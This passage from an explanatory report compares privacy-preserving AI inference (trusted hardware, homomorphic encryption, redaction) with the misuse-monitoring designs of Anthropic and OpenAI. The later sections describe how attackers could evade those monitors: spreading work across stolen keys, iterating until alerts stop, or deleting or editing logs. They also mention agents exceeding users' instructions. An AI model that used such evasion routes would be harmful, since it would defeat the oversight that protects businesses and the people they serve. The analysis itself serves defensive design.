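Trail of Bits' *PCC*, a 2024 commentary, raised a similar concern about Apple. It called the security design excellent but warned that attestation gives users only limited guarantees when Apple controls the attestation keys. It also noted that some Apple chips then had a flaw called LeftoverLocals, which could let an attacker on the same machine read a model's answers to someone else. Apple's non-targetability requirement would make this flaw harder to exploit. Apple had not yet released the software, so the commentary relied entirely on Apple's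 announcement and, unlike the reviews of Google and Meta, could not check the code for mistakes.

### Why do critics say this falls short of end-to-end encryption?

Companies invite a comparison with end-to-end encryption when they add these services to encrypted messaging apps, and EFF objects to it. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) point out that end-to-end encryption helps give a mathematical guarantee that a messaging company cannot read messages. They are less concerned about AI features that run entirely on the phone, but they do not accept that a TEE resolves the conflict between AI and secure messaging when the work moves to a company's server.

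Mallory Knodel, who studies encryption and internet policy, argues that the design of end-to-end encryption is secure because certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, whereas the design of a TEE is secure only if the hardware is. A messaging company that owns every server its messages pass through still has only scrambled text, because the keys are on users' phones. In a verifiable cloud, the key and the readable prompt are inside a machine that the operator can open.

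*AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, an article by the ACLU, a US civil-liberties organisation, lists three promises that a service like Meta's must keep at the same time. The machine must not let data out, it must run exactly the software the user expects, and the user's device must be able to confirm this remotely. At NEAR AI, attackers broke the first promise even though the software was still the expected version. The article calls confidential computing especially shaky against an adversary as powerful as Meta, and attacks published since then support that view.

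Mathematical guarantees have limits too. In December 2026, after news of weaknesses in widely used encryption algorithms, *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026) called for the industry to move urgently to better algorithms, which already exist. Users mainly need to keep their software up to date. A verifiable cloud can fail if either its encryption or its hardware is flawed, and replacing a flawed chip in thousands of servers takes much longer than updating an app.

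EFF's standard is fair for WhatsApp, because its messages already had stronger protection before anyone asked an AI to summarise them. A summary can also expose messages from other people in the conversation who never chose to use AI. But a verifiable cloud is clearly better for someone who would otherwise paste a blood test into an ordinary chatbot, whose provider can read everything.

### Could a government order the operator to change the software?

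A government that wants someone's prompts could order the operator to approve a version of the software that copies them. Signal said in a 2024 keynote about the data large US firms hold that companies "will ultimately comply with government mandates". Apple faced a similar order in 2016, when the FBI persuaded a court to order the company to write software that would weaken the passcode protection on a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so no appeals court decided whether the order was lawful.

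A court could forbid the company from discussing the order, but the altered software would still have to appear in the transparency log. Researchers might not be able to examine it for weeks, and the company could disguise the change as an ordinary programming mistake. Venice's weakness shows that reviewers can overlook a serious flaw for months even when nobody has tried to hide it.

Apple's rule against targeting individuals makes an order aimed at one suspect harder to carry out. Take again the example of 1,000 servers, 10 of which can decrypt each request. If 205 servers ran the altered software, the chance that at least one of them could decrypt a given request would be:

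**1 − (795 ÷ 1,000)¹⁰ ≈ 90%**

Those servers could also decrypt about 90% of everyone else's requests. A judge who would approve surveillance of one person might refuse to expose millions of people, and a change that large would be more likely to attract attention. But the software inside the TEE can read prompts, so an altered version could search all of them for a name and report only the matches.

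The log does not help if the government attacks the hardware. De Meulemeester and colleagues list access compelled by police or governments as one way someone might install their device. A machine with a forged attestation appears to run approved software, so the log contains no suspicious entry. An order to hand over a chipmaker's signing keys could have the same effect. Apple requires two independent roots of trust in Google's data centres, so a government would have to compromise both. But Apple, Google, Intel and NVIDIA are all American companies, and a US court could send orders to each of them.

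Public logs therefore make secret surveillance of many users risky for an operator that wants to keep their trust. They offer much less protection to one person whom a capable government is determined to watch.

### Which attackers does a verifiable cloud keep out?

| Who wants the prompt | Ordinary hosting | Verifiable cloud | Local inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee acting alone | May be able to open it with the right permissions | Needs a flaw in the software or access to the machine | Has nothing to open |
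| A criminal who breaks into the provider | Can take stored chats and read new ones | Can read new ones if the TEE is off or its software has a flaw | Has to attack the user's device |
| A court that wants last month's chats | Can order the provider to produce them | Finds nothing readable at the provider if the software deletes prompts | Can order the user to produce them, or have the device seized |
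| The operator as a whole, or a government directing it | Can read prompts at will | Has to log altered software, hide a flaw in it or tamper with the hardware | Has to get altered software onto the user's device |

Verifiable clouds improve most on ordinary hosting in protecting old conversations. They also protect considerably better against staff and most criminals, provided the operator keeps the TEE switched on and the user's device checks every server. The evidence from Phala, NEAR AI and Venice suggests that buyers should ask a small provider for a professional audit and not settle for public code.

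Local inference still protects better against the operator, anyone who can give the operator orders, and anyone with access to its buildings. A whistleblower at an ordinary company could reasonably send thousands of pages of its accounts to a well-audited verifiable cloud, since the company is unlikely to have someone inside the data centre. If the accounts belong to an intelligence agency, the whistleblower would be safer using a slower and weaker model on a laptop with the network switched off.

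## Can encryption or redaction remove the need to trust the hardware?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) has to decrypt a prompt before the model can process it, so anyone who breaks the hardware's protections can read it. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. Secure multi-party computation splits the data among several servers so that none of them can read the input. Both methods can keep a prompt secret without relying on secure hardware, but they are slow. Redaction removes personal details on the user's device before the rest of the prompt is sent, which needs less computation but hides much less.

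### Adding two numbers without seeing them

Suppose a user wants a server to add 5 and 7 without learning either number. In a toy version of FHE, the user picks a secret key, 73,291, and adds a random multiple of 100 to each number, turning 5 into 205 and 7 into 307. The user then adds a random multiple of the key:

**205 + 56 × 73,291 = 4,104,501**

**307 + 93 × 73,291 = 6,816,370**

The server receives only the two large numbers and adds them to get 10,920,871. When the user divides this by the key, the remainder is 512, and its last two digits give the answer, 12.

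Multiplication works too. If the server multiplies the two encrypted numbers, the user gets a remainder of 205 × 307 = 62,935, which ends in 35. But the random hundreds, called noise, are now much larger, and the method works only while the disguised result stays below the key. If the server multiplies again by an encrypted 2, disguised as 402, the result passes 25 million, which is above the key, and the user gets 75 instead of 70.

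Longer calculations therefore need bootstrapping, an operation that reduces the noise without revealing the data. Kun (2026), in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*, calls bootstrapping the slowest part of homomorphic encryption. Kun works on HEIR, Google's tool for converting ordinary programs to run on encrypted data.

Anyone could guess the toy key, so real systems use far larger numbers and different mathematics. Kun explains that unless somebody breaks the cryptography, the computer doing the work gets no information about the inputs, the outputs or anything in between. *EncryptedLLM* (De Castro, Escudero and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to chatbots. The server runs the model on an encrypted query, and only the client can read the result.

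### Why do language models run so slowly under encryption?

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying numbers by weights and adding the results, which suits FHE. Between these steps, the model applies non-linear functions such as SiLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. Calculating SiLU exactly requires an exponential and a division, but the FHE schemes researchers use for language models work mainly by addition and multiplication.

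Researchers therefore replace such functions with polynomials, as *MOAI* (2026) does for SiLU in the model Llama 3 8B. A simple polynomial for SiLU is:

**SiLU(x) ≈ x/2 + x²/4 − x⁴/48**

When *x* is 1, this polynomial gives 0.729, close to the true value of 0.731, but when *x* is 4, it gives 0.67 instead of 3.93. A polynomial that stays accurate over a wider range usually needs higher powers, which means more multiplications in a row, more noise and more bootstrapping. On unencrypted data, these functions take little computation compared with the rest of the model.

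Kun measured a 4,000-fold slowdown on a small network that detects credit card fraud. The network took 0.5 milliseconds on ordinary data and about 2 seconds on encrypted data, even though it was too small to need bootstrapping. Kun's colleagues reduced the slowdown for a recommendation model to about 50-fold by using a graphics chip. But that figure compares an encrypted run on a graphics chip with an unencrypted run on an ordinary processor, so it understates the slowdown from encryption.

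### Belfort's encrypted chatbot

On November 30, 2026, the encryption company Belfort released Bel-0, a public preview of a chatbot that runs entirely on encrypted data. De Poorter (2026), in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, reports that it runs the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B on eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips. It starts answering within five seconds and then produces about two tokens a second, more than 20 times as fast as the best academic prototypes. A 300-token answer, or a little over 200 words, takes:

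**300 tokens ÷ 2 tokens per second = 150 seconds**

That is two and a half minutes, or nearly three at the more precise speed of 1.7 tokens a second given in Belfort's *Current limitations*.

The preview does not yet provide the privacy that Belfort advertises. De Poorter, the company's chief executive, writes that only the user holds the key to read the answer, but WIRED found that the public demonstration used a shared key held on Belfort's server. Belfort says that all users of the preview share one secret key, and it has published the seed that generates the key. Anyone who obtains an encrypted prompt can therefore decrypt it. Belfort's demonstration page suggests lab results as a topic but tells people not to submit real sensitive data.

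This is a shortcut in the preview and not a flaw in FHE. Testers have already run Bel-0 with their own keys. But for each secret key, the server needs about 45 GB of evaluation keys, which let it compute on the user's data but not decrypt it. Uploading them over a home connection at 20 megabits per second would take five hours. For a million users, the server would have to store 45 million GB.

Belfort acknowledges the system's other limits. A prompt can be at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, which is too short for many blood test reports, and the prompt and answer together can't exceed 513 tokens. The system handles one request at a time and doesn't use earlier messages to answer a follow-up question. The encryption doesn't hide from the server when a request arrived, how large it was or which internet address it came from. Users also have to trust the program on their own device that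 encrypts the prompt.

Bel-0 also doesn't prove that the server ran the right model. A dishonest operator could run a worse model and return its answer in valid encrypted form. The user's text would stay secret, but the user might rely on a bad answer.

For an individual, the choice of model is a bigger drawback than the speed. A compressed version of an 8-billion-parameter model fits on an ordinary laptop, so the person with the blood test could ask about it there without sending anything to Belfort. FHE becomes worthwhile when a model is too large for the user's computer or when its developer will not release the weights. Belfort plans versions with 27 and 70 billion parameters, starting with Bel-1 in 2027, and aims by 2029 to make encrypted AI cheaper than running models in-house. Even the 70-billion-parameter version would be far smaller than some of the strongest open-weight models,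 which have about a trillion parameters.

### Splitting the computation between machines

Secure multi-party computation hides a number by breaking it into random-looking shares. To hide a 5, the user's device might send 83 to one server and 22 to another. These add up to 105, and the last two digits give 5. The device splits a 7 into 41 and 66 in the same way. To compute 5 plus 7, the first server adds its shares and keeps the last two digits, 24, while the second does the same and gets 88. The device adds 24 and 88 to get 112, which ends in the correct answer, 12. Neither server can learn anything from its own shares.

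People have used this method to analyse the gender pay gap and to run a sugar beet auction, according to the conference talk description *Computing on Stuff That You Don't Even Know* (MRMCD, 2026). Language models are harder because the servers must exchange data to calculate non-linear functions.

*FuseFSS* (2026) reports a test with two servers, each using one graphics chip. They ran BERT-large, an older language model much smaller than those used in chatbots, on 128 tokens in 3.0 seconds, compared with 4.0 seconds for the best earlier system of this type. The run required the servers to exchange 2.4 GB of data and use 37 GB of key material prepared beforehand. BERT-large analyses a text in one run, but a chatbot runs its model again for each new token, so a long answer would need much more data and key material.

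The user also has to trust the two servers not to combine their shares. Choosing unrelated companies in different countries would complicate a court order and make collusion less likely, but not impossible. *FuseFSS* also assumes that both servers follow the agreed procedure.

*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) splits the work differently. The user's device calculates the non-linear functions, and a server does most of the multiplication by weights. For example, to multiply the private number 5 by a weight of 3, the device adds a random mask of 20 and sends 25. The server returns 75, and the device subtracts 3 × 20 = 60 to get 15. Tables calculated in advance from the model's weights let the device remove the masks without doing all the multiplications itself.

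This puts almost no extra load on the server, but it requires an open-weight model and constant communication. If one token took 200 exchanges of 10 milliseconds each, the user would wait two seconds for it, plus computing time. Merbaum and colleagues therefore consider the private mode practical only over very fast connections. They suggest using it inside a data centre, where a trusted chip, perhaps in a TEE, would pass work to untrusted ones, but the user would then depend on the trusted chip again.

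### Removing personal details before sending

Someone who can't wait minutes for an answer can still send less personal information. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model that finds personal details in text. It has 1.5 billion parameters and can run on a laptop or in a web browser, so the original text does not have to leave the device. The filter looks for names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, identifying dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords.

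In the blood test, the filter should replace the patient's name and date of birth with labels and leave the medical values. A hosted model could then explain the high result. The patient might need to add their approximate age, since it can affect what counts as normal.

OpenAI (2026) tested the filter on PII-Masking-300k, a large set of artificial examples. The filter found 98.0% of the identifying text (recall), and 94.0% of the text it flagged was identifying (precision). F1, which combines the two measures, was 96.0%, or 97.4% after OpenAI corrected errors in the test's labels.

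| Test | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k, original labels | 98.0% | 94.0% |
| Passwords and other secrets in program code | 96.5% | 74.7% |
| Artificial medical and legal questions | 79.5% | 41.4% |
| The same type of questions, after extra training on a tenth of the training examples | 96.0% | 96.3% |
| Addresses introduced by a clear phrase such as "my address is" | 41.4% | 98.9% |
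| Details with digits spelled out as words | 67.4% | 71.5% |

Even 98% recall can leave something behind in a long document. If the filter had a 98% chance of catching each of 50 details independently, the chance that it would miss at least one would be:

**1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%**

The medical and legal results are more worrying for someone sharing blood test results. The filter scored poorly partly because the evaluation counted only details about the person asking and included unusual account numbers. Extra training largely solved the problem, but a patient is unlikely to have hundreds of labelled examples for this. It would be more practical for the patient to read the redacted text before sending it.

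The filter also does worse in some languages. In one set of artificial examples, its recall was 95.6% in English but 71.5% in Turkish. If a user gives an account number a nickname early in a conversation and reveals the number much later, the filter often fails to connect the two.

### What does redaction leave readable?

Even a perfect filter would leave the subject of the prompt readable. OpenAI illustrates Privacy Filter with a work email about a product launch. The filter removes the names, the launch date, a file number and the sender's phone number, but a reader can still tell that the company is planning a launch. If the plan is a trade secret, these redactions do little to protect it.

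A distinctive story can also identify its author. Suppose someone writes that they are the only female surgeon at a small island hospital and have just reported a colleague for drinking. The message contains no name, address or date, but many people on the island would know who wrote it. Privacy Filter has no category for employers or occupations, and OpenAI says the filter often keeps details that are not strongly linked to a person. Removing all such details might make the message impossible to answer.

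OpenAI calls the filter one part of a wider system and says it is not an anonymisation tool. If the user is logged in, the provider also knows whose account sent the redacted text. Redaction can reduce the harm from a leak or a curious reviewer, and is especially useful for keeping passwords out of prompts. It would not make an ordinary hosted service safe for the whistleblower, because the redacted accounts would still describe the fraud and probably reveal which organisation committed it.

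### What can the provider still do about misuse?

With FHE, the provider does not have to give users the weights. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) describes the usual division, in which the server holds the weights in readable form and the client holds the prompt and the secret key. The provider can therefore still withdraw the model, limit the number of requests and ban accounts.

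But the provider reads neither the prompts nor the answers. It could run a safety classifier on an encrypted prompt, but the result would be encrypted too, and only the user could decrypt it. In principle, the server could still use that result to block an answer. If the classifier produced an encrypted 1 for a harmful request and 0 for any other, the server could calculate:

**encrypted answer × (1 − encrypted result)**

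A harmful request would then produce only zeros. This would further slow an already slow system, and the provider would never know it had blocked anything. With no flagged conversation to review, it would need evidence from elsewhere, such as a police investigation, to justify most bans.

The approach of Merbaum and colleagues gives the provider even less control, because it works with models whose weights are already public.

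Redaction leaves most misuse monitoring intact. The provider can still see a request for help making a poison without the sender's name, and can still compare requests from the same account. But removing names can make threats harder to judge. If the filter replaces an intended victim's name with a label, a reviewer may not be able to tell whether the user plans to hurt a neighbour or is writing about a character in a novel.

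## Can the customer keep the logs while the provider looks for misuse?

A provider can compare a business customer's requests over several weeks only if somebody stores them. Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed in the summer of 2026 about who should do so, but by September both had announced designs that let the customer keep the text. The provider's software still scans it for misuse, but the provider's staff do not read it.

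### Anthropic's 30-day rule

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, it made 30 days of data retention a condition of using them. The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose chats Anthropic already stored, but it affected businesses that had negotiated zero data retention (ZDR). Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, an analyst's note for corporate buyers, describes the rule as overriding those agreements.

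A business could avoid the rule by staying with older Claude models. It could also turn on retention in one workspace, a separate area of its account, and keep zero data retention (ZDR) elsewhere. If it bought Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, the stored text stayed with Amazon or Google.

Anthropic's main reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. It was also concerned about stolen accounts. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that criminals had misused business customers' credentials, and that this is hard to detect without watching for abnormal traffic. Anthropic says it never trains on business data without explicit permission.

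As well as limiting and logging its reviewers' access, Anthropic promised to delete the text automatically after 30 days, unless its systems had flagged it or the law required Anthropic to keep it. Eligible organisations could add their own encryption keys and get a record of when Anthropic's staff had opened their data.

In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also thought the rule could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one.

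### Why did businesses object?

According to Mentat's unsigned online article *Zero, with an asterisk*, Microsoft told its employees the day after the launch not to use Fable 5 for work, even though Microsoft resells the model.

The most specific objections to storage by the provider come from Anthropic's account of its talks with more than 100 customers. A company that lets another firm store sensitive data may have to notify all its customers and change its contracts with them. Some industries also have strict rules about who may see legally privileged documents, reports on drug safety or financial information that is not yet public. Even a discreet reviewer at Anthropic might therefore not be allowed to read them. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* also describes storage by the provider as awkward to approve under the EU's data protection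 rules.

Court orders were another concern. The 2025 order to preserve OpenAI's logs did not cover API customers with ZDR, but businesses using Fable 5 under the 30-day rule would not have that protection if a court gave Anthropic a similar order.

### OpenAI's alternative and Anthropic's reversal

On August 19 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding misuse across several requests while keeping zero data retention (ZDR). Aleah Houze, the company's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either conversation could be ordinary research, but together they might suggest a planned cyberattack.

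OpenAI and Anthropic therefore agreed about the problem. According to The Next Web, The Wall Street Journal described the preview as an attempt to win over customers unhappy with Anthropic's rule, and Bloomberg named Microsoft and the data company Databricks among the early testers.

Reuters reported a day later that Anthropic planned to let businesses keep the required logs in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic announced this system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes the change as a retreat after pressure from business customers.

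Until EFS was ready, Anthropic allowed eligible customers to use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with ordinary ZDR. This is hard to reconcile with its August statement that retention was essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. However, Anthropic limited the arrangement mainly to customers' internal business applications, where the customer knows who its users are, and could withdraw it if someone misused the models. It may have decided that going a few months without stored logs was an acceptable risk with companies it had chosen.

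The 30-day rule remains the default for everyone else who uses Anthropic's strongest models, including Fable 5.2, which came out in November.

### How does Private Safety Processing work?

OpenAI has described its system only in outline. Automated checks examine each request from a business's application in isolation, as they already do under ZDR. The prompt and answer then stay in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing a version that stores them on its own servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have.

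Automated systems then read related requests together. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how the systems identify related requests or how far back they search. If they find a risk, the customer gets a full alert and OpenAI gets a safety signal containing only a category and a severity. From that signal, OpenAI might learn that an account shows signs of a serious cyberattack, but not the target or anything the user wrote.

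OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff cannot open the conversation. The customer investigates using its own records and can choose to share some of them with OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

OpenAI planned to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. As of early December, it does not appear to have published the paper or announced a general launch.

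### How do Enterprise Frontier Safeguards work?

Anthropic's system has three parts, which customers can turn on separately: storage in their own cloud account, encryption with their own keys, and fully automated review. A customer that moves its logs but does not choose automated review may still have Anthropic's reviewers looking at flagged conversations. With all three turned on, the system works as follows:

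1. The customer's application sends a request to Claude, and Anthropic's real-time classifiers check it.
2. The prompt and the answer go into the customer's cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's key. Anthropic keeps no copy once the transfer is complete.
3. Anthropic's automated systems read a rolling window of this traffic, looking for signs of serious misuse, stolen credentials or agents that exceed their users' instructions.
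4. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create an alert called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers.
5. The customer's security team collects the Safety Case, examines the original conversations and decides what to do.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, adds that security teams can feed these alerts into their existing network monitoring software. If a business uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, that cloud provider runs the safeguards and the data stays in its cloud.

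A rolling window drops the oldest requests as new ones arrive. Anthropic's announcement does not give the window's length. Popular AI expected that customers would have to keep 30 days of logs (*Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, 2026), but The Stack reported after the launch that customers could apply their own retention policies.

The length matters because a patient attacker can spread out the work. In the earlier example, 10 suspicious requests out of 100 raised the odds that an account belonged to an attacker from 1 in 100,000 to 19 to 1 in favour. If the window covered only half of those requests, with 5 suspicious ones among them, the odds would be:

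**(0.1 ÷ 0.01)⁵ × (0.9 ÷ 0.99)⁴⁵ ÷ 100,000 ≈ 1 in 73**

Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that EFS entered public beta on November 24. It is still limited to eligible organisations and does not yet support Microsoft's Foundry platform. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, customers using EFS also cannot submit new batches through the API, which are large groups of requests for Claude to process later, or use Anthropic's hosted agent service.

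| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | EFS with all three options (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is stored | With Anthropic or the cloud company | With the customer; a version on OpenAI's servers is in development | In the customer's cloud account |
| Who controls the keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer, in the version on OpenAI's servers | The customer |
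| What automated systems read | Prompts and answers | Prompts and answers from related requests | Prompts and answers |
| How far back they can look | 30 days | Not stated | A rolling window of unstated length |
| What the provider's staff can learn | The content of flagged conversations | The alert's category and severity | No conversation content; Anthropic does not say whether it gets a copy of the alert |
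| Who investigates | Approved reviewers at the provider | The customer, though OpenAI decides on enforcement | The customer |
| How a customer can contest a decision | The provider can reread the conversation | By choosing to share evidence with OpenAI | The customer clears false alarms itself; the announcement describes no appeal to Anthropic |
| Status in early December 2026 | The default for Anthropic's strongest models | In testing, with no general launch announced | Public beta for eligible organisations |

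### Is this still zero data retention?

Popular AI objects that EFS still requires a copy of the text and only moves it to the customer, whereas ordinary ZDR didn't require either side to keep one. A bank using EFS builds up a detailed record of what its employees asked an AI. Somebody suing the bank could ask a court for that record, and a criminal who broke into the bank's cloud account could steal it.

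For many large companies this is still a clear improvement. They already store emails and customer records under similar rules, and their security teams know how to protect them. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Wells Fargo's chief information security officer, Munish Kumar Sharma, says the bank helped shape the system because its industry needs it. Wells Fargo is a demanding customer, so its endorsement is useful, although Anthropic chose which customers to quote.

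The provider's software can still read text encrypted with a customer-managed key, because it has to decrypt the text to look for misuse. Suppose a clinic's app sends a patient's blood test to Claude, and the PDF goes into the clinic's encrypted storage. Anthropic's system has to use the clinic's key to read the PDF later. Anthropic says the clinic's cloud service records each use of the key, so the clinic can see when it happened. As Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* explains, the clinic can also remove Anthropic's access to the key, though the clinic would presumably then lose access to the strongest models.

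But the record of key use can't show what the software did with the text after decrypting it. The clinic has to take Anthropic's word that the software neither copied the PDF nor showed it to anyone. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia makes a similar point about OpenAI's system, saying that the design is entirely feasible but that verifying it is the difficult part. Running the monitoring software inside an attested trusted execution environment (TEE) would help, and OpenAI's plan to combine its safety checks with Private Inference may eventually do this.

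### What if a criminal has stolen the customer's key?

Suppose a criminal steals an insurer's API key and starts using it at 1 a.m. on Saturday. The criminal's AI agents break into other companies' networks in small steps that each look like routine technical work. Pogorelec describes a real operation against about 50 organisations in which one agent assigned tasks to others and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next.

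The insurer is well placed to deal with this. Its security team can see at once that no employee should be scanning a foreign bank's network in the middle of the night, whereas a reviewer at Anthropic might wonder whether the insurer had hired someone to do it. The team can cancel the key within minutes, and it has good reason to, because the insurer is paying for the criminal's requests and could be blamed for the attacks.

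The insurer has to notice the alert first. If nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, the criminal will have had 56 hours. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliate raided more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. OpenAI's design has an advantage here because the provider also gets a signal and could suspend the key over the weekend. But the provider wouldn't know whether the activity was an attack or an urgent security test, so it might cut off the insurer's legitimate work.

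A thief who has stolen an administrator's password for the insurer's cloud account as well as the API key might be able to delete the alert before anyone reads it. The insurer could reduce this risk by sending alerts straight to a separate system.

Smaller companies often lack the round-the-clock staff that large ones usually have. Investigating 20 alerts a day at half an hour each takes 10 hours of skilled work. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS and customers pay their cloud provider for storage, so staff time may well be the largest cost. Writing about OpenAI's system, Gogia says ZDR moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it.

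### What if the customer is the attacker?

Criminals could set up a company that claims to test its clients' security, then use its account to attack businesses that never hired it. Under EFS, the alert would go to the attackers. They could learn which activity triggered it, change their methods and try again until the alerts stopped.

Anthropic would still have some defences. A new company may not qualify for EFS, which Anthropic developed mainly with banks and other large organisations. The real-time classifiers can still block dangerous requests. Anthropic also says it keeps the results of its safety classifiers under ZDR to enforce its rules. An account that keeps triggering those classifiers may therefore stand out, even if nobody can read what it sent.

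OpenAI's design works better against a dishonest customer, because OpenAI can close the account without the customer's cooperation. But the attackers would also receive the full alert and could use it to improve their methods.

A company made up entirely of criminals is probably less common than an honest company with a dishonest employee. Both designs should work reasonably well if the security team is independent of the suspect, but they work badly if the suspect is on the team or is a senior manager whom the team hesitates to report.

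Companies that build products on Claude are a harder case, because the person misusing the model may be one of their paying customers. Cognition, which makes AI coding agents, told Anthropic that under EFS its customers' data and identities would never leave Cognition. Cognition would therefore have to investigate its own customers and decide whether to ban them and lose their business. A banned customer could move to another product built on Claude, and Anthropic might not recognise them.

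Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement whether EFS can compare one customer's logs with another's. If it can't, an attacker with keys stolen from three companies could divide the work across them so that no one company's logs looked very suspicious.

### What happens to an alert when only the customer can read the evidence?

A conversation that triggers an alert may be an attack, an authorised test or a false alarm. Under the 30-day rule, a reviewer at Anthropic could read it and decide which it is. Under OpenAI's design, the category and severity may be the same in all three cases, and OpenAI has to rely on what the customer chooses to show it.

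Suppose OpenAI suspends 100 accounts after serious alerts, and 90 belong to honest customers. If 80% of the honest customers and half of the attackers then send convincing explanations, the result is:

| | Accounts suspended | Accounts restored | Accounts still closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customers | 90 | 72 | 18 |
| Attackers | 10 | 5 | 5 |

OpenAI would have given half of the attackers their accounts back, and more than three-quarters of the accounts that stayed closed would belong to honest customers. Some of those customers might be law firms or hospitals that could not share the evidence for the same reason they wanted ZDR, which is that their data was confidential. The figures are invented, but the problem would remain unless alerts were very accurate or honest customers were much better at proving their innocence than attackers were at faking it.

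Attackers could also edit the records before sharing them. A provider could detect this by keeping a fingerprint of each conversation, like those that let users check software in a verifiable cloud. The provider could not read the conversation from its fingerprint. Neither company mentions such a check in its announcement. Even with one, attackers could still withhold incriminating records.

Under EFS, the customer can close the case. This is reasonable when a bank finds that an alert came from its own security test. But if the bank finds that an employee carried out a real attack, it can quietly dismiss the employee to protect its reputation, and the businesses the employee attacked may never find out. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic's reviewers could have seen the flagged conversations and warned the victims, as the company did in the espionage case of September 2025.

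A provider could require customers to report confirmed attacks on outsiders, or appoint an independent reviewer whom both sides trust. Either would bring back some of the outside scrutiny that customers wanted to avoid, but only for the most serious cases. Tetali lists appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems with such designs.

### What can a provider keep under zero data retention?

Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI will keep its exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. Its staff review these images so that the company can meet its legal duty to report them. The exception seems justified, but classifiers make mistakes, and if a hospital sends a clinical photograph of a child, someone at OpenAI could end up looking at it.

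Anthropic's exceptions are broader. Even under ZDR, Anthropic may keep data when the law requires it, and may store flagged prompts and answers for up to two years. It lists this exception under a heading that applies "regardless of arrangement", which seems to include EFS. Yet Pogorelec reports that under EFS neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the text reaches the customer's storage. A business that needs certainty should ask Anthropic for a written answer about flagged conversations.

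A developer can also give up ZDR without realising it. ZDR covers a blood test PDF that the clinic's app sends directly in a request, but if the developer uploads the same PDF through Anthropic's separate file service, Anthropic keeps it until someone deletes it or it expires. Data from code that Claude runs on Anthropic's servers can remain for up to 30 days. The API usually doesn't block these features for customers with ZDR, so the developer may get no warning.

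### Why can't consumers get the same protection?

Neither system covers people who use a chatbot through a personal account. Axios reports that Private Safety Processing is for eligible business and API customers, and that ZDR does not apply to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans. Anthropic also excludes its Free, Pro and Max plans from ZDR. A more expensive personal plan allows more use of the model, but it doesn't give the customer the right to keep conversations off the company's servers.

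The practical reasons for this are fairly strong. Most people have no cloud storage account to hold their logs and no security team to investigate alerts. The designs also depend on the customer being an organisation that can supervise its users. If someone planning a poisoning used a personal version of EFS, the alert would go only to that person.

OpenAI's approach could work better for consumers, since the provider would still get a signal of misuse and could close the account. But an individual would find it harder than a bank to contest a mistaken ban. For example, a novelist banned over a fictional murder might have to hand over an unfinished manuscript to show that it was fiction.

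EFS protects the employer's data from the provider, but people who use AI at work get only part of that benefit because the employer decides who can read the logs. If an employee asks the company's assistant about a worrying blood test, Anthropic's staff may be unable to read the question, but the employer's security team could find a copy in the logs.

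## What is lost when safety checks run where no one at the provider can read the prompt?

The monitoring systems that Anthropic and OpenAI designed for businesses rely on a customer who can open a flagged conversation and investigate it. A verifiable cloud for the general public would have no such customer. The provider could still run a safety classifier inside the trusted execution environment (TEE), next to the model, and let only a safety signal leave. Its staff would then have to decide what to do about an account knowing only, for example, that the classifier had detected possible fraud of medium severity.

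Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team working on such systems, says their unsolved problems include trust boundaries, software updates, appeals and incidents. OpenAI wants to extend this work beyond its business customers. Its job notice *Software Engineer, Private Computing* describes a team that aims to keep data private "even from OpenAI" in the API, ChatGPT and future consumer devices, and to connect these features to the company's safety systems.

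### Running the check inside the server

A classifier inside the TEE can read a prompt as easily as the model can, because the software there has already decrypted it. The classifier also has to be fast. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a small classifier that, in one pass, judges a prompt and its answer, sorts any harm into 14 categories and recognises 11 ways of getting around safeguards. Its performance is competitive with that of classifiers 23 to 90 times its size.

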